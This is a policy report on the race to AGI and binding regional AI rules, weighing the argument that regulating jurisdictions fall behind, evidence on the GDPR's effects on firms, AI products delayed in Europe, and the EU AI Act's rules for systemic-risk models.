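# The race to AGI and binding regional AI rules: can they coexist?

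## The race to AGI and the argument that regulated jurisdictions fall behind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. A few companies in the United States and China are competing to build it. The European Union, several American states, China and South Korea have passed AI laws that carry penalties, each applying only in its own territory. Opponents say that a jurisdiction that regulates alone falls behind rivals that don't. Defenders reply that the burden is small, that it also falls on foreign companies, or that it is worth bearing.

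Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice of definition determines when the race ends. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri defines it as systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities in the domains that matter to national power, above all planning, reasoning and autonomous decision-making. Software that automated most office work would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Abiri's. Politicians who talk about winning the race usually just say "AI", without specifying what would count as winning.

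### Who is racing, and what for

In late 2026, the leading frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached) are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) come next, six to nine months behind according to the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). The European Union has no company in either group; its best-known developer is Mistral, of Paris. Abiri cites figures showing that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

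A company's lead in AI can help it extend that lead. American labs earn far more than Chinese ones, Wang writes, and the revenue lets them hire talented engineers, many of them from China, who come for the pay, the computing power and the colleagues. Some people expect a much stronger effect if AI becomes good enough to do AI research, because it would then speed up its own improvement and whoever got there first would keep pulling further ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that argument years ago. It is the main reason to think that a few months could matter more in AI than in, say, car-making.

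Governments have other goals in the race. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a hearing in May 2025 by saying that "the country that leads in AI will shape the 21st century global order" (transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman*, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could become able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and a 2017 state plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030. According to Wang, however, some Chinese researchers think that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than building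 ever better models, so the two countries may not be running quite the same race.

Some writers doubt that "race" is the right word. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the American alarm over a DeepSeek model in January 2025 with the alarm over Sputnik in 1957, and ask how real the contest is. Bauschard's objection is narrower, and I think most readers would find it harder to answer.

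Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, factory robots and the number of people who use AI every day. Bauschard argues that what matters is a specific gap in capability that the other side can't counter, and no one can tell from the claim "China has the lead" whether such a gap exists.

### Binding rules, and whom they reach

In this report, a rule is binding if it is a law with penalties, and regional if it applies in one state, country or bloc rather than worldwide. Plenty of AI governance is not binding. Abiri points out that the governments' only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration was to meet again.

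Regional rules come in two kinds, and most of the confusion about falling behind comes from running them together.

A market-access rule applies to anyone who offers a model or product in the territory, wherever they built it. For example, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act whether it trained the model in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou. A location rule applies to anyone who develops a model in the territory, wherever they sell it. Copyright law is an example. If a country requires a licence to copy books and pictures for training, the requirement normally covers copying done inside that country, so a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. OpenAI told the British government in April 2025, in a submission that Abiri quotes, that companies choose where to train according to regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance.

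Location rules and market-access rules put different companies at a disadvantage. A location rule burdens only the developers who stay in the country, and those who leave can still sell there. Developers can't avoid a market-access rule by moving, only by giving up their customers in the country. That is easier for a large foreign company with markets elsewhere than for a local start-up with no other market, so a market-access rule can burden domestic companies more even when its wording is the same for everyone.

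Market-access rules can also spread beyond the market they govern. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which happens because global firms find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The effect depends on a market too large to give up, authorities who set stricter standards than others and have the capacity to enforce them, and rules that are costly or impossible to apply to one market only. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. The EU blocked the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after the US Justice Department had approved it. That ended the deal, because two firms can't merge in one place and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is in production. Once the EU required USB-C charging ports on phones, Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C.

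AI only partly meets that last condition. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about how a company trains or tests its model tends to affect the model worldwide, but switching off a feature for European users is cheap. The legal scholar Kai Purnhagen and the agricultural economist Justus Wesseler argued in 2026 that the Brussels effect can also reverse. When compliance costs a lot and other markets are attractive enough, firms withdraw or move production, and the EU loses some of the market power that made them comply. They call this the Icarus effect. Their cases are rules on deforestation, product design and supply chains, so whether the effect applies to AI is an open question.

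### The falling-behind argument

JD Vance, the US vice president, made the best-known version of this argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (full speech in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). A few months later, Cruz applied the argument to competition with China, saying that the way to win is to out-innovate the Chinese, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

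Neither of them set it out as a chain of reasoning. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The rule slows developers appreciably.
2. It slows only the developers of the jurisdiction that passed it.
3. The lead lost in this way is large and lasting.
4. Losing that lead does more harm than the risk the rule avoids.

The conclusion, that the jurisdiction should not regulate alone, follows only if all four hold. Each has something going for it.

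Abiri, who rejects the argument, lists the ways its supporters think regulation slows development: compliance takes money and staff away from development, approval takes time in a field where models become obsolete within a few months, and researchers and investors move to places with lighter rules. In Paris, Vance cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as evidence. He said that smaller firms face endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some have simply blocked European users.

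Cruz's argument begins in the 1990s, when the United States left the internet mostly alone and Europe chose what he calls a "heavy-handed prior approval" approach. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says the European approach "killed the tech industry". The gap is weak evidence for that claim, because Cruz himself names the shale gas and oil boom as its other driver, and the boom had nothing to do with internet law. Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, accepts that digital regulation has real costs, particularly for small firms, but gives much more weight to Europe's shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports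 that after the May 2025 hearing, Cruz said all four witnesses had called an EU-style approach disastrous. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry executives, who know the costs of regulation best but would also have to pay them.

The claim that only the home side slows down is obviously true of a location rule. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made it about an executive order of President Biden's, which he said had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The claim is much weaker for a market-access rule, and Vance's Paris speech is evidence against it. He complained that European laws burden America's most productive technology companies, and if they do, they don't slow only Europeans. The claim is stronger when an American legislature writes the rule, because the leading developers are American and their Chinese rivals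 can rely on a vast home market.

Supporters of this argument expect a lost lead to be large and lasting because data centres are expensive for latecomers to match, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and customers have trouble switching once they have built a model into their business. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a small slip looks dangerous. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks worry about such an erosion of the American lead. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, accepts a version of this premise when he says that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead. For example, a rule that delays American developers by two months and Chinese developers not at all would leave the Americans six months ahead if they started with an eight-month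 lead, but behind if they started with a one-month lead.

The remaining argument weighs the harms of each outcome. If China wins, Cruz says, AI will be "a tool for global surveillance and control". Cruz once asked Elon Musk how likely it was that machines would take over, and Musk said 10 or 20 percent within ten years. GovTech reports that Cruz replied that he preferred "American killer robots" to Chinese ones. Cruz was joking, but his answer rests on the premise that the danger is coming anyway and the open question is which country it will come from. Trump said much the same in September 2026, arguing that winning would itself help with the risks because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

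Cruz has also made a better argument for this premise. *Will AI's Future be American?* holds that criminal, tort, contract, child safety and consumer protection laws already govern AI, so state laws aimed specifically at AI are "needlessly duplicative and punitive". If that is right, an extra rule adds little safety, and even a modest loss of ground in the race outweighs that benefit. The argument is plausible, but most of those laws work after someone has been harmed, which helps little when the harm is a loss of control over AI or an engineered epidemic.

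Most of these speakers accept some rules. In September 2026, Vance called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). Trump also said some regulation was necessary, but didn't specify which. They argue that the wrong rules, or too many of them, would make the country lose the race, which is much easier to defend than a ban on regulating but also much harder to test.

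Vance also makes a separate argument that people often confuse with this one. In Paris he warned that established companies ask for safety rules to keep out newcomers. When AI executives called for regulation in September 2026, Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. He may be right, but this argument concerns who profits from a rule inside one country, and it would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

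### Abiri's reply

Abiri names and argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", a doctrine which holds that in a race for frontier AI, every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so states should win first and deal with the problems later. According to Abiri, the doctrine assumes that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that oversight slows development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than lightly governed AI takes away. Abiri calls the second of these the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing because it holds that regulation causes a lot of drag.

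Abiri uses benchmark results to argue that a lead in AI does not last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's computing infrastructure. Abiri attributes this to AI know-how spreading through every available channel. Developers publish their models, researchers change employers, and costs collapse, so a follower can match last year's achievement for a fraction of the price. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million on a training run to match a model that had cost its American competitors about $100 million, though Abiri notes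 that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

These figures stop in early 2025 and slightly overstate the support for the thesis. When two models both approach full marks on an exam, the gap between their scores closes whether or not they are equally capable. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, still counts the American lead in months at the end of 2026 but finds the gap in computing power widening. A lead of months isn't durable in any ordinary sense, so a weaker form of Abiri's point still holds. But the lead may not need to be durable. Abiri concedes that if one year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, the sacrifice "might prove rational". People who expect AI to accelerate its own development believe something very close to that, and exam scores from 2024 can't disprove it.

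Chinese developers have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This supports Abiri's argument more than the scores do. To the extent that followers learn from the leader's models, a rule that delays the leader also delays them, so the lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay.

The evidence on whether regulation slows companies down comes mostly from other industries. Firms that tested products in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reports that common standards for documenting the origin of data cut by 58 percent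 the time it needs to clear outside data for use.

But much of this evidence doesn't bear on whether a binding AI law slows anyone down. The drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, and having no regulator would have been faster still. IBM is describing standards it adopted for its own data governance programme. The survey that Abiri offers as early data on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. Sandboxes give firms an easier way through the rules, but Cruz also praises the British ones and has introduced a SANDBOX Act that would let AI developers request two-year waivers from federal regulations. Evidence that supports both his bill and Abiri's rebuttal can't do much to settle their dispute. Abiri also admits that bad rules do real damage, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law that raised the sector's costs by more than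 $50 billion a year. The remaining claim, that a rule's design matters more than its existence, is probably true, but it means people have to argue about each law separately.

On security, Abiri replies that in the near term deregulation leaves cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation unchecked. In the medium term, it removes barriers to biological weapons, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, it encourages states to deploy AGI that nobody can control, with no second chance if it goes wrong. Abiri also considers the objection that democracies must reach AGI first to build in their own values, and answers that without safeguards the first builder would soon lose the technology to thieves and imitators, having done the research for everyone else.

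This is the most persuasive part of the article, but it also creates a problem for any regional rule. If dangerous models spread across borders that easily, a law in one place does little about a model from another. Abiri accepts this, writing that unilateral approaches are likely to be inadequate against cross-border risks, and calls for international coordination. The article therefore makes a strong case against deregulation everywhere, but a weaker one for Brussels or Sacramento regulating first.

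Abiri's argument has two further gaps. The doctrine it refutes, that speed outweighs *any* reduction in risk, is more extreme than what Vance and Cruz usually say. And none of the three assumptions matches the premise that a rule slows only the home side. Abiri does provide some evidence on that premise, noting that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and that Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's security assessment. This is good evidence that American developers aren't the only ones who face regulation. But it is also evidence that rules can cause a six-month delay, which counts against the reply on drag.

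### What it would mean to coexist

People who ask whether regional rules can coexist with the race to AGI may be asking whether the rules will survive it. Lawmakers under competitive pressure can repeal, postpone or weaken a law. When China issued its 2023 measures on generative AI, officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, and Reuters linked the softer text to Beijing's wish to support the industry.

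The question may instead be whether the rule still reduces safety risks when companies elsewhere build the leading models. A law can remain in force for decades without binding any of those companies. A market-access rule has some influence over foreign developers because they want customers in the jurisdiction, but it has none over a company that stays out of that market, and little over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

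Or they may be asking whether the jurisdiction itself keeps its AI capability and its access to AI products. A country can have one without the other. Every leading model can be on sale in a country with no frontier developer, and foreign companies can withhold their products from a country that has promising developers of its own.

A rule can succeed in one sense at the expense of another. If legislators weaken a rule until no company objects to it, it will stay in force and drive nobody away, but it will hardly reduce risk. A strict rule may protect residents from a harmful product by keeping it off the market, but they also lose the product's benefits. People who say that a law "works" or "failed" usually mean only one of these senses and don't say which.

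For any particular law, the dispute then comes down to questions of fact:

- Whom does the rule bind: developers in the territory, everyone who sells there, or only companies above a certain size?
- What did it cost them in money, staff, computing power and delay?
- Did developers comply, withhold products or leave?
- Did the jurisdiction fall behind because of the rule, or was it behind already for other reasons?
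- Did competition change the rule, and if so, did lawmakers repeal it, postpone it or weaken it?

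## Europe's data protection law: measured effects on firms and on access to AI products

The best evidence of how binding regional rules affect digital firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Economists have had eight years to study its effects, and Vance cited it in Paris as a warning. Although the GDPR isn't an AI law, AI companies have blamed it, along with a newer EU competition law, for keeping their products out of Europe.

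### What the law requires and whom it reaches

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email or IP address. Firms must keep records of how they use such data, protect it, report breaches promptly, and correct, delete or transfer a person's data on request. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue, according to INFORMS, an American research society.

Much of the law's wording is open-ended. For example, it requires firms to take "appropriate" security measures but leaves them to judge what is appropriate given the state of the art, the cost and the risks. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that estimate compliance costs at between $1.7 million for a small or medium-sized business and $70 million for a large one.

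The GDPR applies to every firm established in the EU, and to firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A company in California with no European customers can ignore it, but a European firm has to follow it even when it handles the data of customers abroad. An American start-up can therefore grow at home first and comply when it enters Europe, while a French one has to comply from its first customer.

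### Fewer investors

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the law affects with the change over the same period in a group it doesn't. The difference between the two changes measures the law's effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

The damage looks worst in venture capital. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment deals in EU technology firms with those in American firms. Its first estimate was 18 percent fewer EU deals after May 2018. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, led its summary of the paper with a fall of more than 50 percent in the money invested. A later press release on PR Newswire gave 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal, and MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* gives 36 percent for the version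 in the journal Marketing Science. All of these estimates show a decline, but quoting only one leaves out how much they vary.

These declines are all measured relative to other places. According to MediaPost, European investment was flat from 2017 to 2018, while investment in the United States and other countries grew by about 50 percent. European start-ups therefore missed a boom rather than losing a third of their funding, and the question is whether the GDPR was the cause.

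Two details in the journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, suggest that the law contributed to the gap. The gap opened mostly after the law took effect in 2018, and much less after the EU enacted it in 2016. It was also widest for newer firms, firms that work with data and firms that sell to consumers, which a privacy law is likely to affect most. However, an American boom favouring the same kinds of firm would produce the same pattern. Diversion is another problem, because a deal moved from Berlin to Boston lowers the European count by one and raises the American count by one, widening the gap by two.

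*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2014 to 2019 and added a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't, so that a boom that lifted all American start-ups equally would cancel out. In Europe's data-dependent industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone, and the lead investor in a completed round tended to be closer to the start-up.

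This is better evidence than the 2018 paper, but it isn't an independent replication, since Jin and Wagman worked on both. It also measures something narrower. Some of the missing rounds may have gone ahead with a European partner, in which case the start-up still got its money. But Europe's capital markets are shallow, as Bradford points out, so a European start-up that loses an American investor may have trouble finding another.

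### Fewer apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The economists attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Because apps that were never made can't be observed, they used a model of supply and demand to compare the app market's long-run state with and without the law. In the model, the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

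These numbers are the most alarming in the literature, and also the least reliable. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), object that the study has no control condition, lacks a key variable, and probably overestimates the exits. A control group is hard to find because the Play Store serves users both inside and outside Europe, so the law affects most apps to some degree. The study therefore largely compares apps before and after the law. If Google had removed old or low-quality apps in the same months, the data would look much the same.

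The drop in new apps is the more convincing half of the result, because a clean-up of old apps wouldn't explain it. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive, a benefit the law was meant to bring.

### Less data, but only slightly higher costs

Demirer and colleagues had records of firms' data use that most researchers lack. A global cloud-computing provider gave them monthly figures for tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021, showing how many gigabytes each firm stored and how many hours of processing it bought. They compared firms that operate only in the EU with similar firms, in the same industries, that operate only in the United States.

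Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored about 26 percent less data and used about 15 percent less computation than expected from the comparison. The law aims to stop firms from hoarding personal data, so the drop in storage isn't a harm in itself. The drop in computation is more surprising, since a firm with less data might have bought more processing power to make up for it.

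To estimate the cost of these changes, the economists used a standard model of how firms combine data and computation. In this model, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can swap one input for the other. The estimates range from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. These low values indicate that firms need the two inputs together, which explains why they cut both. At 0.44, for example, a firm lowers its ratio of data to computation by only about 4 percent if data becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to computation.

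The model can then be used to estimate how much more expensive data became, given the prices firms faced and how much they cut back. The estimated increase was 22 percent on average and 28 percent for software firms. But data makes up only 23 percent of what firms spend on data and computation together, and that spending is a small part of their budgets. The variable cost of production therefore rose by only 0.62 percent in software, 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. Across EU firms in those industries, this still adds up to €18.1 billion a year.

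The first premise of the falling-behind argument is that a rule slows developers appreciably, but a cost increase of 0.62 percent is hard to call appreciable. However, the estimate excludes multinationals, firms that never started, any effect on innovation, and fixed costs, such as the lawyers a firm hires regardless of how many customers it has.

American firms may not be a reliable comparison group either. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites catering to audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR did not bind, also reduced their connections to outside technology providers. If American firms changed their behaviour because of the GDPR, comparing European firms with them understates the law's effect. But it would also weaken the argument that the law makes European firms fall behind, because their rivals were affected too.

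### The largest firms got off lightly

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside companies that provide advertising, visitor statistics and other services to more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large companies, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, partly because companies owned by Facebook and Google gained share.

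In the working-paper version, Johnson and colleagues report that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Websites may have rushed to drop smaller suppliers before the deadline, then restored them when no fines came.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms and for firms that rely more on computation. Together, the studies support a specific version of Vance's complaint. The GDPR was hard on small firms, and most of Europe's digital firms are small. It was a minor burden for the American giants, some of which gained market share from it.

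Not every study finds harm. Demirer and colleagues cite Zhuo and others, who found no short-term change in how internet networks in GDPR countries connect to one another, compared with networks elsewhere. They also cite Aridor and others, who found that the data advertisers could still collect became more valuable on average. The first finding covers only internet infrastructure, where a privacy law would have little direct effect. The second suggests that when firms lose some of their data, they lose a smaller share of their revenue.

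### AI products that reached Europe late

None of those studies covers the period after ChatGPT's release. The usual evidence on AI is a list of products that Europeans received late or not at all.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, now Gemini | March 2023 (US and UK) | July 2023 | GDPR, raised by the Irish regulator |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 (US) | March 2025, text chat only | GDPR |
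| Llama 3.2 vision models (Meta) | September 2024 | Licence excludes users based in the EU | "Unpredictable" EU regulation, mainly the GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | October 2024 (US English) | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Licence excludes users based in the EU | None named in the licence |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad (Apple) | September 2026 | No date as of August 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

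The EU's AI Act does not appear in the last column. When people say that "AI regulation" keeps AI out of Europe, they are usually thinking of products that were held up by privacy or competition law.

Meta's assistant was delayed the longest. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, asked the company to hold off on training its models with Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after privacy campaigners had filed complaints in eleven countries. Meta agreed but called the request a step backwards for European innovation. It said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product, so it would not launch there yet. Nine months later it launched the assistant with fewer features and a model it hadn't trained on those posts. The law did cause a delay, but Meta's claim that it needed the data first turned out to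 be wrong, or at least not a firm condition.

Britain kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but Bard and Meta AI both launched there before they reached the EU. Bard launched in Britain in March 2023, at the same time as in the United States, and Meta AI arrived in October 2024, five months before its EU launch. The difference probably comes from how the regulators handled the cases and how much trouble each company expected from them, since the text of the law can't explain it.

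### The dispute over Siri AI

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU passed in 2022, is a competition law for "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other companies depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give rivals free access to the operating system features that its own services use. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations.

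On 8 June 2026, Apple unveiled Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and announced that it would not offer it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple says that as soon as Siri AI launched there, regulators would require the company to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and the power to control other apps. Security researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants would reach the same functions safely, and wanted to phase it in over 18 months after the launch, but the European Commission refused.

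Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple hadn't offered a compliant solution and had instead asked for an 18-month exemption, which he compared to a driver asking the police for an exemption from the speed limit. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in the new market for AI assistants. It also says the DMA lets gatekeepers take security measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified.

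Both sides agree that Apple wanted to launch first and open up about 18 months later. They disagree over whether that amounts to a plan for compliance or a head start.

Siri AI is available to Europeans on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads, because the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to all three devices, so neither law can be what keeps Siri AI off European iPhones. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a blog post, takes the Mac launch as a sign that Apple's security argument is hollow, since the Mac is the more open system. That isn't quite fair to Apple, which doesn't have to give rivals Siri's privileges on a Mac.

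Google faces the same obligation and has kept its assistant on the market. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, describes what Google reserves for Gemini on Android phones: the long press on the home button, the always-listening "Hey Google" circuit, data from other apps and the ability to operate those apps. The Commission has since issued a decision that gives Google until 2027 to open such features to rivals, according to a legal commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, which also questions whether the Commission has the capacity to supervise the result. Google's case shows that a company can operate under the rule, but Google was able to launch first and open up later, which is roughly what Apple asked for.

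*Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that some critics think Apple is withholding the product to put pressure on the EU. Some evidence supports this. Apple published a statement on the DMA's effects on European users in September 2025, months before the Siri dispute became public. In 2024 it had also blamed the DMA for holding back the first Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones about five months after their American launch even though the DMA had not changed. Part of that delay may have been unrelated to the law, because the update that brought the features to Europe also added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

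The length of the delay should help show which explanation is right. If Apple needs time to build a safe intermediary, Siri AI should arrive around March 2028, when the 18 months Apple proposed would have ended had it launched in Europe in September 2026. If Apple is using the delay as a bargaining position, the product should arrive sooner, once the Commission makes concessions or Apple loses enough sales. Scott Morton expects Apple to start selling phones with the new Siri to 500 million Europeans before long. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held a "constructive" call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In mid-August there was still no launch date (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

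Siri AI is unavailable in China as well as in Europe (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The new Siri was also late everywhere. MacRumors (2026) reports that people who join an American class action over the delay will probably receive at least $61 per eligible iPhone.

### Falling behind in using AI, and in building it

The product delays are mostly evidence about the use of AI. Europeans got Meta's assistant 18 months after Americans did, and were still waiting for the new Siri on their phones when Lefebvre wrote. These delays were a real loss to them, but didn't slow the development of the underlying models. Apple isn't a frontier developer, and its new Siri relies on Google's technology, which Google keeps improving even while the new Siri is unavailable on iPhones in Europe. The wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 is the main case that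 involves a frontier model.

Some of the delays do affect developers, though on a smaller scale. Apple says that developers located in the EU can't test or use the new Siri features in their iPhone apps. Meta's licences go further by denying the Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4 to companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use finished products that contain those models. An American start-up could therefore build a service on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, but a Parisian start-up could not build the same service. The EU's rules apply to both companies when they sell in Europe, but Meta's response put only the European one at a disadvantage. The practical harm was probably modest because other open-weight models, including China's Qwen, were available.

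Scott Morton argues that the DMA could eventually help Europe build AI. If Google can't reserve the best features of Android for Gemini, a new assistant can compete on its merits, and investors have more reason to fund one in Europe than in a market that Google might close to rivals. There are no results yet to test this prediction against. The first to benefit might well be OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have assistants that Europeans want.

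The GDPR studies suggest that a law of this kind would do little harm to large companies that spend heavily on computing, as all frontier developers do. Applying the findings to these developers is a long extrapolation, however, because Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals, their data end in 2021, and they studied firms that store customer records, not firms that train models on a large part of the internet. The GDPR affects a frontier developer more by limiting what it may train on than by raising its costs. When Meta paused its training on European posts, it went without some data for about a year, until the Irish regulator let it proceed in May 2025. Moving the work to another country would not have helped, because the posts belonged to people in the EU.

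The effect on future companies is harder to judge. Mistral was founded in Paris in 2023, five years after the GDPR took effect, so the law didn't make it impossible to start a model developer in Europe. But the venture capital studies suggest that American investors became warier of young European firms that work with data, and a future frontier developer looks like such a firm when it starts out.

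## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter aimed directly at frontier developers, whom lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. The chapter sets conditions for access to the EU market, so it binds American and Chinese developers as well as European ones. Its rules went ahead on schedule, but the EU has postponed most of the rules in other chapters for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

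### Two categories of model

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Any company that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It must also give information to businesses that build on the model, and a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These duties are mostly paperwork, and a developer that publishes an open-weight model under a free licence is exempt from some of them unless the model is in the more capable category.

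The EU's AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" that could significantly affect the EU through the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

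Nobody can measure that kind of risk directly, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. In 2024, Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

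6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about a thirteenth of it.

Developers can contest the presumption by showing that a particular model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It can change the threshold too, and may have to as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

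A developer of a systemic-risk model has four extra duties:

- test the model by current standards, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

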